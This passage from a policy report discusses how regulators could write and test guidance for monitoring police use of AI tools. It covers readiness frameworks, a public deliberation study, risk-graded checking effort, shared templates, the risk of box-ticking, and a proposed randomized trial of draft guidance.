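Some evidence suggests that many police forces don't follow national advice. In 2022 the College of Policing recommended that forces replace DASH, a checklist for assessing the danger to domestic abuse victims, with DARA, which predicts risk better. According to Jorgensen and colleagues, 20 of 39 forces were still using DASH in August 2025. They also report that, as of 2025, police forces had published only two records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which is voluntary for them. The reasons are unclear from these figures. A force may agree with the advice but lack the money to retrain its officers or change its record system.

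Involving practitioners in designing the guidance could help. In 2020 Michael Madaio and colleagues designed an AI fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They found that a checklist could structure informal checks and support people already raising concerns, though its effect would depend on the organisation's culture. They did not test whether the checklist made any system fairer.

The Ministry of Justice booklet also came out of long work with staff, and participants in the November 2025 workshop on language models tried the software as well as discussing it. This probably made their advice more practical, but neither project has reported whether teams that used its advice found more faults.

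Other research suggests that a good document is not enough if the organisation isn't ready. In *Beyond Model Readiness*, Legara, Jose and Martinez (2026) describe two AI projects in a large public school system. One estimated young pupils' body measurements from photographs to help identify children who needed a referral. The team had an early model within two months, but needed more than six months to arrange access to additional schools. The other project analysed recordings of children reading aloud to spot those at risk of falling behind. Before it could expand, reviewers wanted rules on who could see the scores, a route for referring children to qualified staff, and a plan for changes of leadership.

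Legara and colleagues use these cases to derive five conditions for using a system responsibly: workable approvals and procedures, suitable data, enough qualified people to oversee it, long-term funding and legal clarity. An organisation that meets only some of them might be ready for a small pilot but not a full rollout. The framework is useful to a regulator because a monitoring plan can fail on any of the five conditions. But the researchers built it from two cases in one school system, so those cases can't also show that it predicts success. Nobody has validated it, and police forces face pressures that schools don't.

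The National Policing Institute in the United States similarly argues that police agencies should build up their governance, staff skills, data and community trust before they choose particular tools. This advice is reasonable, but it is based on argument rather than testing.

### What the deliberation study adds

At the workshop where groups rejected individual risk scores, Jorgensen and colleagues also studied how people decide whether a police use of AI is acceptable. They invited about 45 people, and 30 came. The participants worked for a day in mixed groups, which the organisers changed at midday. The groups had an information sheet on each of the 13 uses and filled in worksheets with a risk rating, their reasons, any checks needed before launch, and what to evaluate and monitor. The organisers analysed 76 worksheets.

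The groups gave only three of the 13 uses an average rating worse than medium risk, but their reasoning is more relevant to writing guidance than their ratings. Although the organisers had framed the day around racial bias, the groups kept returning to whether the tool works, whether it brings a real benefit, and whether everyone shares that benefit, rather than working through a list of ethical principles. The plan's value check comes from this finding. The Society of Evidence Based Policing makes a related criticism of the Responsible AI Checklist, saying it leaves open whether a tool improves what it was meant to improve.

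Transcribing and translating calls, statements and interviews divided the groups more than any other use. One group rated it low risk, three medium and one unacceptable. The group that rated it low risk trusted data security, training and existing rules. The group that rated it unacceptable was worried that software would misunderstand victims and witnesses, and that Black people would suffer most. Participants also wanted to know who is responsible for making sure a transcript is correct, which is a good reason to name the owner near the top of a plan.

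Every group in the study considered the uses in the same order, so tiredness or earlier discussions may have affected later ratings. The researchers did not record the conversations. They studied judgements about hypothetical uses, so they can't say whether a deliberation changes what a force does a year later. They also warn that citing the results as community support for a tool would misuse their work.

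A little evidence suggests that outside questioning changes how officers think. Northumbria University's *Police use of AI more responsible* reports that officers who took proposals to the West Midlands data ethics committee learned about the technical, legal and ethical sides of AI, and one described having "my eyes opened". That is encouraging, but it is the officers' own account. None of these policing studies compares teams that had a particular document with teams that didn't, and a regulator would need that comparison to know which wording works.

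### Fixed numbers or principles

Principles can cover tools that don't exist yet. Numerical thresholds are easier to follow and inspect, but a national threshold may be wrong for a particular use, and suppliers may tune their products to pass it. Participants at the language model workshop could not define "good enough", although they agreed on human experts as the benchmark.

A regulator can get most of the benefit of both by publishing default numbers and letting forces depart from them if they give a written reason. A force that wanted a trigger of 12 instead of eight would have to explain, before launch, why it could accept missing more faults. Police already know this approach from the Police Race Action Plan, a 2022 programme to reduce disparities affecting Black people, under which forces are meant to "explain or reform" racial differences in their use of powers such as stop and search.

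The same reasoning applies to templates. If every force fills in the same fields, a regulator can compare their entries, and small forces don't have to design their own templates. But the contents have to be local, because the College of Policing requires forces to test machine-learning tools on their own data, however much testing others have done.

### Matching the effort to the risk

Delivery teams could not run the full plan for every piece of software that suggests better wording. The EHRC tells public bodies to match their effort to a policy's possible effect on people with protected characteristics, and the College of Policing says testing should be proportionate to risk.

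This runs into the problem Relins and Birks raised about summaries, that routine output can later inform a serious decision. Software that sorts incoming reports, for example, may look harmless but can do harm if it repeatedly ranks one kind of crime last. Relins and Birks also argue that many small uses can together change what a force knows and how it decides while regulators watch a few conspicuous tools, so they propose treating all of policing as high-stakes.

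They are right about the problem, but their answer would stretch a small staff thin. If every tool needed six hours of checking a week, a force with 20 tools would need three full-time reviewers. It would be better to grade each tool by the most serious decision its output can affect and to check the grade regularly.

| Where the output can go | Example | Minimum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere near a decision about a person | Drafting a staff newsletter | An owner, an inventory entry and a way to report problems. Once a year, someone traces 20 outputs to see where they went. |
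| Into a case file or someone else's decision | Transcribing an interview | The full plan above |
| Straight to a stop, an arrest or a decision to protect someone | Live facial recognition | The full plan, with outside reviewers and monthly results to the regulator |

The tracing exercise responds directly to Relins and Birks. If two of the 20 outputs traced from a summarising tool considered harmless turn up in child protection files, the tool moves up a level. Tracing only 20 outputs will sometimes miss rare uses, so staff should also be able to report one at any time. The exercise doesn't fully address the point about cumulative effects, but a force that traces outputs from all its tools will at least see which teams depend on them most.

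### One document or several

A police force answers to several regulators, and each has good reason to publish its own guidance, because their laws differ and a joint document can take months to agree and longer to change. But the delivery team, probably the group with the least legal training, then has to combine the separate guidance.

The regulators could keep their separate guidance for lawyers and senior officers, and agree on a single monitoring template for delivery teams. Each row would list a check and the duties it serves. The comparison between Black and white speakers, for example, would serve both the equality duty and the requirement for accurate personal data. The team would do the check once and send the same result to whoever asked. If two regulators wanted different things from the same check, they would have to settle it between themselves.

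Someone would have to maintain the template, and in policing the obvious candidate is PoliceAI. The UK government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet* says that PoliceAI will offer services to help forces comply with existing guidance. But PoliceAI also supplies tools, so the regulators should keep the final say over the triggers.

### Box-ticking and small forces

Critics of checklists say that people fill them in to satisfy someone else and then stop thinking. Hospitals have had mixed results with them. When eight hospitals around the world introduced a surgical safety checklist from the World Health Organization, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Hospitals across Ontario later introduced surgical checklists and reported almost universal use, but a study of 101 of them found no significant fall in deaths. The difference may be that the first eight hospitals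 had training and enthusiasm that many in Ontario largely lacked.

Policing faces this risk too. The Society of Evidence Based Policing reports that the Responsible AI Checklist is increasingly a condition of funding. A team that would lose funding by answering "no" has a strong reason to answer "yes".

The best protection is to ask for answers that someone can check. A team can answer "Do you monitor for bias?" by ticking a box, whereas "How many passages did you check in April, and how many had errors in each group?" requires a figure, and an inspector can ask for the recordings behind it. Teams can still invent figures, but that is misconduct, and far fewer people will do it than will tick a box too generously. If a form asks only for numbers, staff may stop looking for problems it doesn't cover. A yearly discussion of the three questions from the deliberation study, with people from outside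 the force, would help to catch those problems.

Small forces have a different objection, which is that they don't have the people. Several kinds of help are available or planned:

- The College of Policing has an Evaluation Advice and Review Panel, whose specialists advise forces on their testing plans.
- Neighbouring forces can share the work. Surrey Police's *Artificial intelligence policy* already covers Sussex as well, so the two could share an analyst and reviewers.
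- A force with too few Black speakers for a quarterly comparison can combine its samples with those of forces that run the same version, or compare once a year.
- A national body can do the specialist work. Relins and Birks argue that people who can evaluate general-purpose AI are too scarce to spread across dozens of forces. They want a national body to publish its methods in detail, because otherwise nobody could check its conclusions.

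Someone local still needs to listen to local recordings. If a force can't find six hours a week to check software that transcribes 400 interviews, it isn't ready to use the software on that scale. It could instead run a pilot of 30 interviews a week and check them all.

### Trying out a draft before issuing it

A regulator can learn a lot about a draft by watching people use it. A trial could work like this:

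1. **Recruit 20 teams.** They should come from large and small forces, prisons and prosecutors' offices, and include the analysts and reviewers who would do the checks.
2. **Give each team the same invented case.** The pack contains a tool's log, test results and complaints, with a fault hidden among them, such as far more errors for one group of speakers.
3. **Compare two versions.** Ten teams, chosen at random, get the existing guidance and ten get the draft. Nobody from the regulator explains either.
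4. **Score the results.** The regulator records whether each team found the fault, what it decided to do, how long it took and which words caused arguments.
5. **Swap the plans.** Each team carries out a check from a plan that another team wrote. If the two teams get different results from the same data, the plan is unclear.
6. **Run the draft for three months in a few volunteer forces.** The regulator counts how many checks happen on time and asks staff why they missed the others.

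Suppose nine of the ten teams using the draft find the fault, compared with three of the ten using the existing guidance. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 50, so the regulator could be fairly confident that the draft is better. If the result were six against four, the regulator would learn little from the score and more from listening to the arguments. The three-month run is necessary because people who can follow an instruction in a quiet room may not follow it when they have 50 cases waiting.

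People from affected communities should also take part. In the deliberation study, community representatives and many of the police knew similarly little about the technology, but the community representatives needed more encouragement to speak. Asking everyone to write down an answer before the discussion would help. Changing the order of the cases between groups, which the deliberation study did not do, would also help.

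The regulator should then rewrite any sentences that confused people and test the new versions on different teams, since the first teams already know what the sentences are supposed to mean.
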